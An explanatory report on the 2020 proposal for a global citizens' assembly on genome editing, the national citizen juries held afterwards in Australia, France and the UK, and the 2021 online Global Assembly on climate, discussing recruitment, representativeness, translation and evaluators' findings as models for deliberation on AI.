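# The proposed global citizens' assembly on genome editing as a model for AI deliberation

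## The 2020 proposal: who would meet, what they would decide and why

The political theorist John Dryzek and 24 co-authors proposed a global citizens' assembly in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, published in *Science* in September 2020. At least 100 lay people from around the world would hear evidence for about a week and then recommend principles for governing genome editing. Since 2023 several groups have called for a similar assembly on artificial intelligence. Possible models for it include the genome proposal and the Global Assembly, which met online in 2021 to discuss the climate.

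Genome editing makes targeted changes to the DNA of a living thing. Researchers have tried it on crops to make them hardier, on mosquitoes to stop them carrying malaria and on cattle to breed them without horns, according to Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. In humans, somatic editing changes cells in one patient's body, and the patient's descendants don't inherit the changes. Most of the controversy is about heritable editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants do inherit the result.

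On 25 November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, which their father carried. Specialists immediately objected that established methods already prevent a father from passing on the virus, as *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* recounts. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for "illegal medical practice" (Liu 2020, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*). Prosecutors had few other charges available because China had guidelines against heritable editing but, as Soni points out, no law against it.

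Rules elsewhere were just as uneven. Liu cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned human genome editing by legislation and four only by guidelines, while nine had ambiguous rules. Dryzek and his co-authors worried that such gaps invite "ethics dumping". *Putting an end to ethics dumping* (Schroeder, 2018) defines this as the export of research practices unacceptable in rich countries to poorer countries with less capacity to regulate. The European Commission coined the phrase, according to The Biologist's *What is ethics dumping?*. Someone who wanted to "perfect" humans by editing their genes could look for a country with weak oversight.

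The *Science* paper calls this situation a global governance vacuum, which is too strong for heritable editing in humans. A survey of 106 countries from the same year found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and none permitted it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the survey's authors, criticizes talk of a vacuum for ignoring this near-consensus. This agreement has lasted. Japan, which Liu listed among the countries with guidelines only, passed a law against gene-edited babies in July 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). As of November 2026, no country's law explicitly allowed heritable editing (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). "Vacuum" fits better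 for laboratory editing of embryos that nobody means to implant, because 56 of the 106 countries had no policy on it. The proposal also covered crops, livestock and wild species, which the survey did not.

A citizens' assembly is a body of lay people, chosen by lot (sortition), who hear evidence, deliberate over several days or more and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, usually of 12 to 25 people. Organisers usually stratify the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education.

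Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known example. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) describes how a market research company went door to door to recruit 99 citizens, stratified by sex, age, social class and region. Over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, the members heard experts, campaigners and personal testimony, talked at tables with trained facilitators, and voted by secret ballot.

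### Who would meet

Dryzek and colleagues wanted a full assembly of at least 100 members rather than a jury. No member would be a scientist, policymaker or activist in the field, according to Science in Public's *Why plumbers and teachers should have a say on designer babies* (2020), the media release for the paper. In longer statements that Science in Public issued with it, Dryzek said that 150 people would be better than 100 and 200 better still, but that money limited the size. Simultaneous translation becomes too expensive beyond about six languages. He reckoned that English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi would reach over half the world's population. That would exclude anyone who speaks none of the six, possibly close to half of humanity. Michael Burgess, a bioethicist and co-author, gave a different reason for stopping near 100: many members of a larger group would sit silent,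 and a much smaller group would lack some perspectives.

Stratified random sampling would spread the membership across nationality, culture, education, age, income, religion and gender. Countries would not have seats. The paper warns that organisers would have to protect the sampling from political interference, and might have to argue for choosing members at random in places where people expect elders to speak for them.

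The co-authors disagreed about what such a sample would represent. Dianne Nicol, a law professor, said that representing the global community was impossible and that any idea of it "should be quashed"; the aim was diversity. Hervé Chneiweiss, who led UNESCO's bioethics committee, said the assembly should aim to be representative. Burgess wanted organisers to deliberately correct a representative sample by ensuring it included enough people with marginalised views. Sonya Pemberton, a documentary maker, said the scientists would select people who showed a genuine ability to engage, which is hard to reconcile with a lottery. A group picked for its range of views can bring out the arguments that exist in the world, but it cannot show how widely people hold them. The paper nonetheless describes the assembly's report as a first draft of informed global public opinion.

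Where possible, members would come from national forums that had already discussed some aspect of genome editing, so they would arrive with knowledge and experience. Baogang He, another co-author, expected more than 20 such forums, with a second random draw among the people who attended. In the United States, Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes planned to hold three deliberations in spring 2021 and then choose a few participants to go on to the global assembly, according to its *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*. Some countries held national juries after 2020.

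Two rounds of recruitment also give people two chances to say no, so those who say yes twice are likely to be unusually keen. Ireland used one round, and the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change* (2018) reports that the recruiting company still had extreme difficulty finding willing people. The post infers that the assembly probably had too many members with an unusual interest in politics.

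The members would meet for a week or more. They would hear experts and advocates, deliberate in small groups, each with a facilitator, and then meet in plenary to produce a report of concerns and recommendations. An advisory committee drawn from the relevant interests and expert communities would check that the information was balanced. Other descriptions of the project are more modest. Two of the co-authors described a five-day meeting in The Conversation on the day the paper came out, and an entry on the Belgian research database researchportal.be lists "at least twenty-four participants".

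### What they would decide

The paper suggests opening with the question "Should there be global principles for the regulation of genome editing technologies?" The members could answer no and leave the matter to each country, or answer yes and work out what the principles should contain. The principles would be modelled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which apply everywhere but which each country carries out in its own way. The assembly would not discuss local applications, such as research on human embryos in the United Kingdom.

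Dryzek and colleagues decline to predict the assembly's principles but sketch two possible ones. The first concerns field trials. Wealthy organisations may want to test new technologies, such as gene drives, in developing countries. A gene drive spreads an engineered gene through a wild population and could kill off a pest. A principle of co-design would specify which of the local people who stand to gain or lose must help plan the trial, and on what terms. The second concerns justice in allocating scarce resources. A gene drive against Lyme disease might benefit a small number of relatively wealthy people, while one against malaria might benefit a large number of poor people. Both examples concern the distribution of power and money between countries, which no national assembly could settle alone.

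Neither concerns gene-edited babies, the subject that had brought the technology to public attention. Nicol wanted the assembly to find out what people hope for and fear, what norms lie behind those reactions, and what makes regulators trustworthy. She said it should not try to decide whether to prohibit heritable editing worldwide. Burgess thought that aiming for consensus would be a mistake, and that the outcome should be judged by whether the process had been fair, inclusive and transparent.

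The report would have no standing in international law, but the authors hoped it would influence the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), national governments, companies and civil society. Burgess went a little further, saying that governments that chose a different policy should have to give reasons. Bjørn Bedsted of the Danish Board of Technology, also a co-author, told Palmgren (2020) in an interview for *Genome editing must be democratised, say leading scientists and practitioners* that citizen engagement was a supplement to representative democracy.

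Funding was to come from bodies with no material stake in the technology, such as the WHO, the FAO, foundations and research councils. Dryzek said that the Australian Research Council already supported the project. The paper names a consortium to run the event, which includes Missions Publiques in France, the Danish Board of Technology, Involve in the UK, the American network ECAST, and university centres in Canberra and British Columbia. People from these organisations co-wrote the paper, so it partly promotes their own services, though few others had their experience. The Canberra centre developed the idea in 2019 with Pemberton's film company, Genepool Productions, which planned to record the whole process so that a wider public could follow it.

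The paper describes two aims that call for different timing. An assembly held just before a UN negotiation could influence the negotiators. One meant to start a public debate should meet early, before people have settled opinions, and the paper favours this option. Mahmud Farooque, who led the American side, is quoted in CSPO's *Who should have a say on editing DNA* as wanting the assembly to happen while both "should we" and "we should not" were still open. But an early assembly may have no negotiation to influence. In September 2020 there was no launch date, partly because of COVID-19.

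### Why lay people, and how good the evidence is

Dryzek and colleagues give three reasons for the assembly, the first of which is legitimacy. People have more confidence in rules that the public helped to make. National elections provide some of that confidence, but there is no elected world government to provide it globally. Dryzek and colleagues argue that a citizens' assembly can fill part of this gap, because non-participants tend to trust the fellow citizens who took part more than they trust politicians.

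Their leading case is Ireland, where they credit assemblies on same-sex marriage, abortion and climate change with altering the law and the character of politics. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) records referendum votes of 62% for same-sex marriage and 66% for allowing parliament to legislate on abortion. It is harder to say how much of this the assemblies caused. In early 2017, while the abortion assembly was still meeting, Farrell and colleagues found that 62% of the public already wanted to repeal the ban. The first survey of members' views, taken on their third weekend, also found that 62% favoured change. Only 9% of members were opposed, compared with 23% of the public, perhaps because conservatives had declined to join. Many members were undecided, and most of the change in opinion came from them moving in a liberal direction.

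Farrell and colleagues still think the assembly mattered. Commentators had not expected such liberal recommendations, and earlier Irish referendums had shown how easily a well-funded No campaign could swing opinion. Voters who knew about the assemblies also voted differently from those who did not, according to an analysis on an LSE blog, but this correlation may reflect other differences between people who follow politics closely and those who don't.

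The bigger difficulty is that Ireland's assembly worked for a government and reported to a parliament, and voters then gave the outcome its final legitimacy in a referendum. No referendum would follow a global assembly, so the Irish case can show that lay people handle a bitter moral question well, but not that their report would carry authority by itself.

Another reason for the assembly is the gap between expertise and public values. Most people have no settled view on genome editing because it is new and technical. Those who do have one are often specialists, but knowing how a technology works does not give them a special right to decide what it is for. Burgess gave the example of people who reject any risk to the global environment. They may accept all the scientists' estimates but put more weight on protecting the environment. The authors argue that in a good deliberation, experts learn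 what the public cares about and the public learns how experts frame the problem.

American forums on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, give this argument some support. In 2018 CSPO brought together 171 people in Phoenix and Boston to discuss how to govern research on it. Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Cooling a Warming Planet?* that fewer than a fifth of the discussion groups favoured spraying particles into the stratosphere, probably the method scientists discuss most. Participants preferred methods that seemed more natural to them. Specialists had not expected this preference and would want to know about it before planning a field trial.

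The paper also argues that lay people are good at reflective judgment because they have no cause to defend. A trial jury, for example, can weigh both sides in a way that the lawyers cannot. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, citizens assess the arguments for and against ballot measures, including one on labelling genetically modified food, and the best arguments they find are often not the ones the campaigns stress. The paper contends that citizens reach agreement by reasoning, rather than bargaining for a compromise as organised interests do, and can arrive at more radical conclusions.

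The *Science* paper cites the French climate convention, in which 150 randomly selected people spent nine months working out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40% within a decade. They heard from more than 100 climate experts and endorsed, among other things, making ecocide a crime. President Macron promised a referendum on that idea but had not held one when the paper appeared, so the convention was evidence of what citizens will propose but not yet of what governments will do. The French members had nine months, and the Irish members five weekends, to consider questions within one country and one political system. The global assembly would have about a week and would work in six languages.

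The paper also claims that the geoengineering forums found ways around impasses that had stuck the experts. Kaplan and colleagues partly support this. Some experts fear that any research puts the world on a slippery slope to deployment, but most participants did not accept this, and 15 of the 26 groups settled on small-scale research. However, participants disagreed about who should provide funding, govern and make the decisions, which is the question closest to the one a global assembly would face. The forums were also not citizens' assemblies. Organisers picked participants for diversity from those who applied, and each forum lasted one day, although the *Science* paper says that citizens normally need at least two or three. By the last session, many participants looked tired or had lost interest. Farooque and Bedsted also worked on the forums project, so the *Science* paper was partly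 citing its authors' own work.

All these precedents are national or local, and according to the 2020 proposal, no one yet had experience with a global citizens' forum. The closest precedent was World Wide Views, which the Danish Board of Technology organised around UN conferences on climate in 2009 and 2015 and on biodiversity in 2012. Citizens in many countries considered the same questions, but they deliberated only with people from their own country. Europolis, a Europe-wide forum, had brought people of different nationalities together and shown that simultaneous translation can work. The first real test of a global forum was the Global Assembly on climate, a year after the proposal.

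### Objections the authors saw coming

Critics of public engagement suspect that it manufactures support for what those in power already want by leaving the official framing of a problem unchallenged. Dryzek and colleagues reply that organisers of health policy forums have learned to guard against this by letting participants question the framing and raise other kinds of reasons, and that citizens sometimes contradict government policy. They add that genome editing has something of a policy void, so the dominant framing is not obvious. This last reply fails for heritable editing, because 75 countries had already prohibited it. The suggested opening question, whether the world needs common principles for regulating the technology, also has a framing. Someone who thinks the world should not pursue some uses at all would have to present that view as a position on regulation.

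To address the worry that nothing would come of the report, the proposal recommends building strong links with the relevant governmental bodies before the assembly meets. Ireland's abortion assembly supports this approach. The government set it up under pressure from an independent member whose support it needed, and a parliamentary committee was waiting for the result. In 2020, no global body had made a comparable commitment. The co-authors who wrote in The Conversation admitted that it remained to be seen whether governments, the WHO or the FAO would take the recommendations seriously.

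The 2020 proposal also acknowledges that an assembly can consider the science only as it stands in the week it meets. It suggests reconvening periodically with different citizens and leaving other bodies to continue the discussion in between. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June 2026 that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. National rules can change even faster than the science. South Africa's research ethics council put a section on heritable editing into its 2024 guidelines and withdrew it in 2025 after protests, and by October 2026 the country was holding a national dialogue on what should replace it, as Wits University describes. General principles of the kind proposed, such as who must agree to a field trial, would probably go out of date more slowly. Each new assembly would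 still need funding, translators and 100 willing new participants.

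## What was done on genome editing after 2020

The organisers planned to draw some of the members of a five-day global assembly of about 100 people from national deliberations. In May 2020 the University of Canberra announced that the project had won more than A$430,000 from the Australian Research Council to hold the assembly and film it as the last part of a three-part documentary series (Corcoran, 2020). The organisers also wanted to test whether watching a deliberation affects viewers the way taking part affects members, according to *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

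Several of the national deliberations took place. As for the global assembly, no record of a meeting can be found.

### The global assembly

CSPO expected the assembly to take place in autumn 2021 and to send its recommendations to the UN Secretary-General and the heads of the WHO and FAO, but it was not held then. The Centre for Deliberative Democracy and Global Governance in Canberra led the project, but its *End of Year Report 2022* mentions only that the "idea" of a global assembly was still attracting interest and support. *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* (February 2024) lists it as a model nobody had yet put into practice. In 2026, the political scientists Felicetti and Frazzetta wrote in the *European Journal of Political Research* that the assembly had been expected in 2024 and had still not happened. By then, a different Global Assembly, on climate,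 had long since become the first of its kind.

The organisers do not seem to have published an explanation. COVID-19 delayed the launch in 2020 but can't explain the years since. A lack of money is a more likely reason, though this is a guess. The Australian grant was about A$4,300 for each of 100 members. Unless other funders contributed, it would have had to cover flights, five days' accommodation, interpreters and a film crew. In November 2026, the website of the Centre for Deliberative Democracy and Global Governance still listed the documentary grant, along with a project on the political dilemmas of AI and genome editing.

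### Australia, France and the United States

When the *Science* paper came out, Involve published a post about it with the same title, *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*. The post said that national events in the US, the UK, Australia and China were planned and fully funded, and that five more, in Belgium, France, Germany, Brazil and South Africa, were well advanced. Felicetti and Frazzetta list Australia, France, the UK and the US as the countries that went on to hold national events.

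Australia was first, with a citizens' jury of 23 people that met at Old Parliament House in Canberra from 17 to 21 June 2021. The jurors considered the conditions under which editing human genomes might be acceptable. The jury was the main event of a community engagement project that ran from 2020 to 2022. The Canberra centre and the University of Tasmania's Centre for Law and Genetics organised it, and the government's Medical Research Future Fund paid for it, according to Participedia.

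Researchers recruited the jurors in an unusual way, first interviewing and surveying 31 people to map the positions Australians hold on genome editing. They then screened 123 potential recruits and picked a group that reflected both these positions and the country's demographics. A control group of 21 other people answered the same kinds of questions without attending the jury. The team also surveyed 1,008 members of the public and 30 experts for comparison.

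Seven experts gave presentations, and the members then drafted principles in small groups and combined them in a full session. The majority was cautiously optimistic. It wanted to restrict human editing to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing deaths in childhood, with regular review of the rules and fair access for those most in need. It also wanted heritable editing to wait for more research and public discussion. The jury had not fully covered research on embryos, so the organisers returned to it in interviews and an online forum. Most members supported such research in principle, but many were uncomfortable with creating embryos for research, and some said they would never accept it.

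The organisers acknowledged that these views largely matched what scientific and policy bodies had already written. This conflicts with the expectation in the 2020 proposal that lay people would notice things specialists miss, as they had in the American forums on geoengineering. The experts may have judged public values correctly. Alternatively, the question may have steered the jury, since asking when editing might be acceptable makes it harder to answer "never".

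The French consultations were looser, with no set question, and covered plants, animals and humans. Regional ethics forums and Inserm, the national medical research institute, ran them in six regions between October 2021 and January 2022, with three to six meetings in each. About 68% of the 184 participants were students, because the organisers recruited through selected schools. Most participants accepted medical editing of humans when less radical alternatives were unavailable. In every region but one, participants wanted to know more about the long-term environmental effects of editing plants. In two regions, participants doubted that citizens could influence policymakers at all.

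The American part is the hardest to trace. Felicetti and Frazzetta include the United States in their count, but in August 2026 CSPO's project page still described its three forums as planned and gave no attendance figures, conclusions or votes. If the forums took place, other deliberations have had little chance to draw on their results.

All four countries are rich and Western, which leaves a serious gap in preparations for a global assembly. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, a 2022 South African study, cites Pew Research Center polling on editing babies to make them more intelligent. In Japan 86% of people called this a misuse of the technology, while in India 64% supported such editing. The Australian and UK juries also considered only genome editing in humans, and did not look at gene drives or field trials in poorer countries, the two subjects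 for which the *Science* paper had sketched possible global principles.

### The UK jury

The UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing met from 13 to 16 September 2022 at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. UK law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the jurors had to say whether there were "any circumstances" in which a government should consider changing that law for serious genetic conditions. Involve's *(When) should we allow genome editing?* describes the jury as part of the global project.

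All 21 jurors had personal experience of genetic disease. Seven had a condition themselves, nine were parents of someone who did, and five were other close relatives. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the organisers assumed that if embryo editing ever became legal, the National Health Service (NHS) would offer it to genetics patients and their families, so they chose jurors from the group they saw as most concerned. They also wanted the discussion to be about disease rather than enhancement.

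Genetic Alliance UK, a network of patient organisations, advertised for volunteers, and 95 eligible people applied. A random number generator picked from this list in four rounds:

- The first round took 12 people who had considered preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test IVF embryos and implant an unaffected one. Eleven of the 12 were women.
- The second added five men.
- The third added seven people from ethnic minorities, then removed four at random because sickle cell disease and thalassaemia had become over-represented.
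- The fourth filled the remaining places from diseases not yet on the list, with an eye to severity.

The organisers aimed for a jury that was three-quarters female, half non-white and mostly of reproductive age. They selected 24 people, but three fell ill before the jury met. All three were Black British and had sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, and nobody similar on the reserve list was free at short notice.

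The jurors spent two days hearing evidence and two days deliberating. Speakers included a bioethicist who argued for embracing embryo editing, another who argued for waiting, a disability advocate, and representatives of Christian and Islamic views. The jurors then voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider changing the law. Most wanted the discussion to start immediately.

The jurors' 15 recommendations would make editing available only when there is no alternative, for example after PGD has failed, and only for conditions on an agreed list. They said the NHS should fund it, insurers should not discriminate, nobody should use it for enhancement, and parents who decline it should suffer no disadvantage. They also proposed making "edited" status a protected characteristic, like race or disability in British equality law. The minority was too worried about the inequalities disabled people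 already face to support editing at present.

It is easy to read too much into the vote. The organisers told jurors to assume that editing would one day be perfectly accurate, so the jurors were not judging the technology of 2022. The motion was only to *consider* a change, and jurors complained that the word "any" made the question leading and hard to refuse, according to the student essay *Benefits and limitations of public participation in decisions about science*. The essay also quotes a juror whose yes was a vote for debate, and perhaps even for restraint, because the juror thought scientists would press ahead regardless and the public needed to be part of the conversation.

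Above all, the jurors were drawn at random only from people who belonged to patient networks, saw the advertisement and volunteered, so the result is not an estimate of British opinion. The jury is valuable for showing which conditions well-informed patients and relatives would want in place, and where they disagree. One juror, whose own illness fell under the definition of "serious", asked the room, "does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" A random sample of 21 Britons might well have included nobody in a position to ask that. The four votes against are also more striking because they came from a group with more to gain from editing than almost anyone.

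The 2020 proposal called for funders with no material stake in the technology. Wellcome Connecting Science, which paid for the jury, belongs to the same company as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a major centre of genome research, and the company's board approved the project's governance. Two of the three independent evaluators worked at the Canberra centre that was leading the global project. The evaluators still made criticisms. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) identifies time as the main pressure and recommends more breaks and more attention to health inequities.

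### Criticisms and replies

The organisers of the UK jury said they were preparing a briefing for policymakers. *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?*, a 2024 essay by a student who campaigns against human genetic modification, found that the briefing had not appeared and that nobody had said who received the results. Felicetti and Frazzetta also could not tell what became of the jury's conclusions, though they allow that the jury may have influenced public debate.

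None of its known audiences makes British law. *The Guardian* covered the vote in March 2023, and the organisers released a film. Anna Middleton, who led the project, later presented the results to an ethics group in Berkeley, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *From across the Atlantic, a novel approach to involving the public*.

The evaluators replied that no regulator or parliament had commissioned the jury, so nobody should have expected an official response. Milne and colleagues (2023), whom the student essay summarises, added that the jury was meant to build "democratic capacity" and contribute to debates about values. They were answering Conley and colleagues, who had argued that public engagement on genome editing mostly consists of limited, expert-led events for volunteers and is unlikely to make policy fairer. The student responds that if these exercises aren't meant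 to influence policy, it is hard to see how the public ever could. The evaluators are right about the jury's formal position, but the jurors wrote 15 recommendations for policymakers and asked for people like themselves to have real influence. The 2020 proposal had advised securing links to government before an assembly meets, and the UK jury had no such commitment.

*Gene editing decisions and democratic participation* (Ragone, 2021) describes two randomly selected panels that met in Lombardy in 2004 to discuss field trials of genetically modified crops. The panels sent recommendations to the regional government, but these had little effect on its decisions. Ragone contrasts this with France's *États généraux*, public debates that are held before each revision of the bioethics law and produce a report for parliament.

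An official consultation does not guarantee influence either, because the authority that runs it can set aside the answers. The UK's fertility regulator consulted the public in 2023 on a proposal to let future rules change without full parliamentary scrutiny. According to the student essay, about 80% of the members of the public who responded disagreed, but the regulator recommended the proposal anyway. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to national opinion.

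The same essay criticises the international summits on human genome editing, where scientists and ethicists discuss what the field should do. At the third summit, in London in March 2023, academics had a session about public engagement, but no members of the public took part in the debate on heritable editing. A sickle cell patient did describe her treatment with a new gene-editing therapy, and patient organisations spoke about access, but their contributions were mainly about somatic treatments.

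Felicetti and Frazzetta criticise the UK jury more harshly, comparing it to a lobbying campaign. In their view, a well-resourced scientific organisation brought together the patients most likely to sympathise and bypassed the civil society groups that oppose editing. They conclude that neither the UK nor the French exercise made policy much more democratic. They go too far in saying civil society had no part in the design, because Genetic Alliance UK recruited the jurors and had a seat on the group that oversaw the question and the evidence. Opponents of editing also addressed the jury. But no campaign group against heritable editing helped write the question, and such a group might have noticed the problem with the word "any".

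A 2025 essay on recent juries and assemblies argues that choosing people at random does not necessarily produce a conversation that is representative or that transforms participants' thinking. It suggests four remedies. The first two, group-building and "skilling up", would give members time to become a group and help in learning to deliberate once they arrive. The UK jury made a start on this by having members draft their own rules for discussion over dinner the night before.

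The other two change who is invited. One recruits people who are invested in the subject, as the UK jury did. The other over-samples marginal discourses, which means giving uncommon viewpoints more seats than their share of the population would. The case for over-sampling is stronger in small groups. If 4% of people hold a view, a random jury of 23 has about a 39% chance of including none of them, compared with under 2% for an assembly of 100. As with any group picked for its range of views, the reasons its members give would deserve more attention than their vote counts.

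## Global citizens' assemblies that met, 2021 to 2026

The Global Assembly brought together about 100 people from 49 countries and territories. Between 7 October and 18 December 2021, they spent 68 hours online discussing how humanity can tackle the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". No government or UN body had asked for the assembly. Foundations and the Scottish Government gave it nearly $1 million, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022). That is about $10,000 per member, roughly three times what the Australian grant offered per member of the genome assembly, although the Global Assembly's members did not have to fly to meetings.

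The Canberra centre and the Danish Board of Technology belonged to the consortium that was to run the genome assembly, and both were also founding partners of the Global Assembly. There is little sign, though, that the Global Assembly grew out of the genome proposal. The executive summary of the organisers' report traces calls for such a body to a 2011 article by Dryzek and others (Global Assembly, 2022). *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation led by a co-author of the genome paper, reports that the ten people in charge came to the idea through social movements, professional contacts or watching the French climate convention (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023).

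The organisers' attendance figures differ slightly. The executive summary reports that 99 of a planned 100 members took part and 98 stayed to the end. The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* reports that 100 people started and 98 finished, with one leaving after the opening session and another at the end of October.

### How the members were chosen

The organisers began in the summer of 2021 by using an algorithm to pick 100 points on the globe at random from a NASA database of population density, with crowded areas more likely to be chosen. They also capped each location to keep populous countries from getting too many seats. China and India still received 18 points each, almost exactly their shares of the world's population (18.2% and 17.8%). The United States received five and Indonesia four.

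Next, the organisers looked for a "community host" near each point, such as a library, sports club or faith group. Each host had to find four to six candidates within 200 km. Hosts were supposed to knock on doors or approach people in the street because, according to the Global Assembly's page *The Core Assembly*, other methods can miss people without a phone or formal address. They also had to avoid recruiting people they knew, and to include both people who considered climate change an emergency and people who did not.

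This produced a pool of 675 candidates. According to UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, a second lottery on 27 September picked one person for each point. The draw matched the whole group to the world's population by age, gender, education and attitude to climate change. The first session was ten days later.

The members were far more representative of the world's population than participants in most international meetings are. Half were women, 60 came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and 70 earned ten dollars a day or less, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*. About a third had never attended school or had left before age 12.

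However, the selection was less random than it looks. Many hosts had little time, and COVID-19 lockdowns often kept them from knocking on doors. A host in a Latin American city told the evaluators that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. Hosts under authoritarian governments were wary of inviting random people to a political event. Some hosts therefore invited people they knew, and several members described their host as a friend or former colleague.

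Curato and colleagues suggest that this way of recruiting gave an unfair advantage to people with connections to civil society groups, but also that a close-knit community may have no strangers to recruit. Either way, the second lottery could ensure the right number of women or older people, but it could not stop the group leaning towards people who already knew an activist or a charity worker.

### What 100 seats can represent

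If seats are proportional to population, a country's expected number of seats is its share of the world's population times the size of the assembly. The table applies this to a country of 5 million people, such as Ireland or New Zealand, in a world of 8 billion, assuming a simple lottery fills each seat separately.

| Size of assembly | Expected seats for a country of 5 million | Chance of at least one seat | Population needed to expect one seat |
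|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 6% | 80 million |
| 300 | 0.19 | 17% | 27 million |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 46% | 8 million |

Even large countries can end up without a seat. Japan could expect about 1.6 seats out of 100 but would have a one-in-five chance of getting none. In 2021 neither Japan nor Mexico got a seat, although each has more than 120 million people. Tuvalu, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas, has about 10,000 people and could expect a seat in one of every 8,000 assemblies of this size.

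The 2021 lottery picked no point in the Pacific islands, Haiti or the Bahamas, which are all badly exposed to climate change. Curato and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. The organisers hope to hold an assembly of 1,000 instead, but a country of 5 million would still have no member more than half the time, and every extra member needs a host and often an interpreter. Reserving some seats for badly affected places would be much cheaper, though the assembly would no longer mirror the world's population. An assembly on gene drives against malaria would face the same choice.

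A single member also can't speak for a country. The *Facilitation Guide* says members represent only themselves, but in the preamble to the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, members write that they were chosen by lottery "to represent the interests of the citizens". The genome paper's co-authors had disagreed on the same point.

### How the assembly worked

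Members spent most of their time in 20 small groups, each with four to six people from nearby time zones, a facilitator and a notetaker. Everyone met in plenary on Saturdays. Robert Watson, a former head of the UN's climate science panel, chaired a Knowledge and Wisdom Committee of nine experts. The committee wrote the question and the information booklet and chose the speakers, who included a climate lawyer, a petroleum geoscientist and a campaigner for making ecocide a crime.

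The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* describes how 20 groups wrote one document. Notetakers recorded what members said, and a team of editors merged similar ideas into a draft. The groups commented on it, the editors revised it, and members voted on each statement. Each statement needed a simple majority to pass, and all of them passed on the first vote.

Members approved the first version of the People's Declaration on 30 October and presented it two days later at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They followed the conference online, revised the text and approved the final version on 18 December. The Declaration calls on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement and to divide responsibility among countries and companies according to their means and past emissions. It also calls for adding a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights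 and for legal protection of nature from ecocide.

Members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% of them needed an interpreter. They could take part in their first language because each had a host who interpreted or found an interpreter. Notetakers also put machine translations of the discussion on a shared screen. These arrangements avoided the limit of about six languages that Dryzek had expected for the genome assembly.

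The quality of interpreting varied widely. Evaluators saw interpreters reduce members' long statements to a single sentence, leaving out stories and nuance. One member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's interpreter was giving opinions the speaker had not expressed. English speakers seemed more confident and appeared to dominate some discussions. Professional interpretation in six languages would probably have been more accurate, but it would have excluded some of the people the Global Assembly reached.

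Alongside this core assembly, anyone could organise a community assembly of three to eight hours using the same materials. About 1,300 people in at least 41 countries did so. There was no lottery for these meetings, and the organisers admit that their connection to the core assembly needs improvement. The organisers hope that by 2030 more than 10 million people a year will take part in a permanent global assembly.

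### What the evaluators found

Curato and 15 colleagues observed sessions, read transcripts and surveyed members in six rounds. They also interviewed members, hosts, facilitators and organisers, but give the number of interviews as 48 in one place and 63 in another. Only 13 of the interviews were with members, all from poorer regions and many living in difficult conditions. The evaluators chose these members to learn how inequality affected the assembly, so their accounts do not represent the average member's experience.

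The evaluation was external but not fully independent. Curato chaired a committee that advised the organisers, her Canberra centre was a founding partner, and one evaluator had been a notetaker. The University of Canberra received a complaint about Curato's two roles, and an external assessment found no prima facie case. The evaluators disclose all this, and many of their findings are unflattering to the project.

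To assess the diversity of views, the evaluators compared the group discussions with the range of views in academic work on climate politics. Most members wanted faster and fairer action within existing economic systems. Some criticised rich countries for their emissions and lifestyles. Hardly anyone challenged economic growth. Nobody denied climate change, although 32% of members had said before the assembly that it was not a global crisis. Many of those interviewed had known too little about climate change to answer that question meaningfully.

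The evaluators suspect that the experts narrowed the discussion. The committee concentrated on what the world could do within five years, so it set aside "degrowth", the idea of deliberately shrinking rich economies. This effect is hard to prove, because 100 ordinary people might not have raised degrowth anyway. The lack of discussion about adapting to climate change is more worrying. Adaptation matters greatly in poorer countries, where 85% of the members lived, but the committee and its booklet focused on cutting emissions.

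**Deliberation.** Members learned a lot but argued much less. Many compared the assembly to a classroom, with the facilitators as teachers. Most expert evidence was recorded on video, so members often had nobody to question. When one member wanted to know why a speaker from the Cook Islands had talked only about women artisans, no expert was there to answer and the discussion stalled.

Politeness also hindered deliberation. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. Groups supported action against ecocide on grounds of fairness without closely examining how it would work. Every statement passed its first vote, but this may reflect a lack of scrutiny as much as real agreement. Members did sometimes disagree, for example over how fast to phase out coal.

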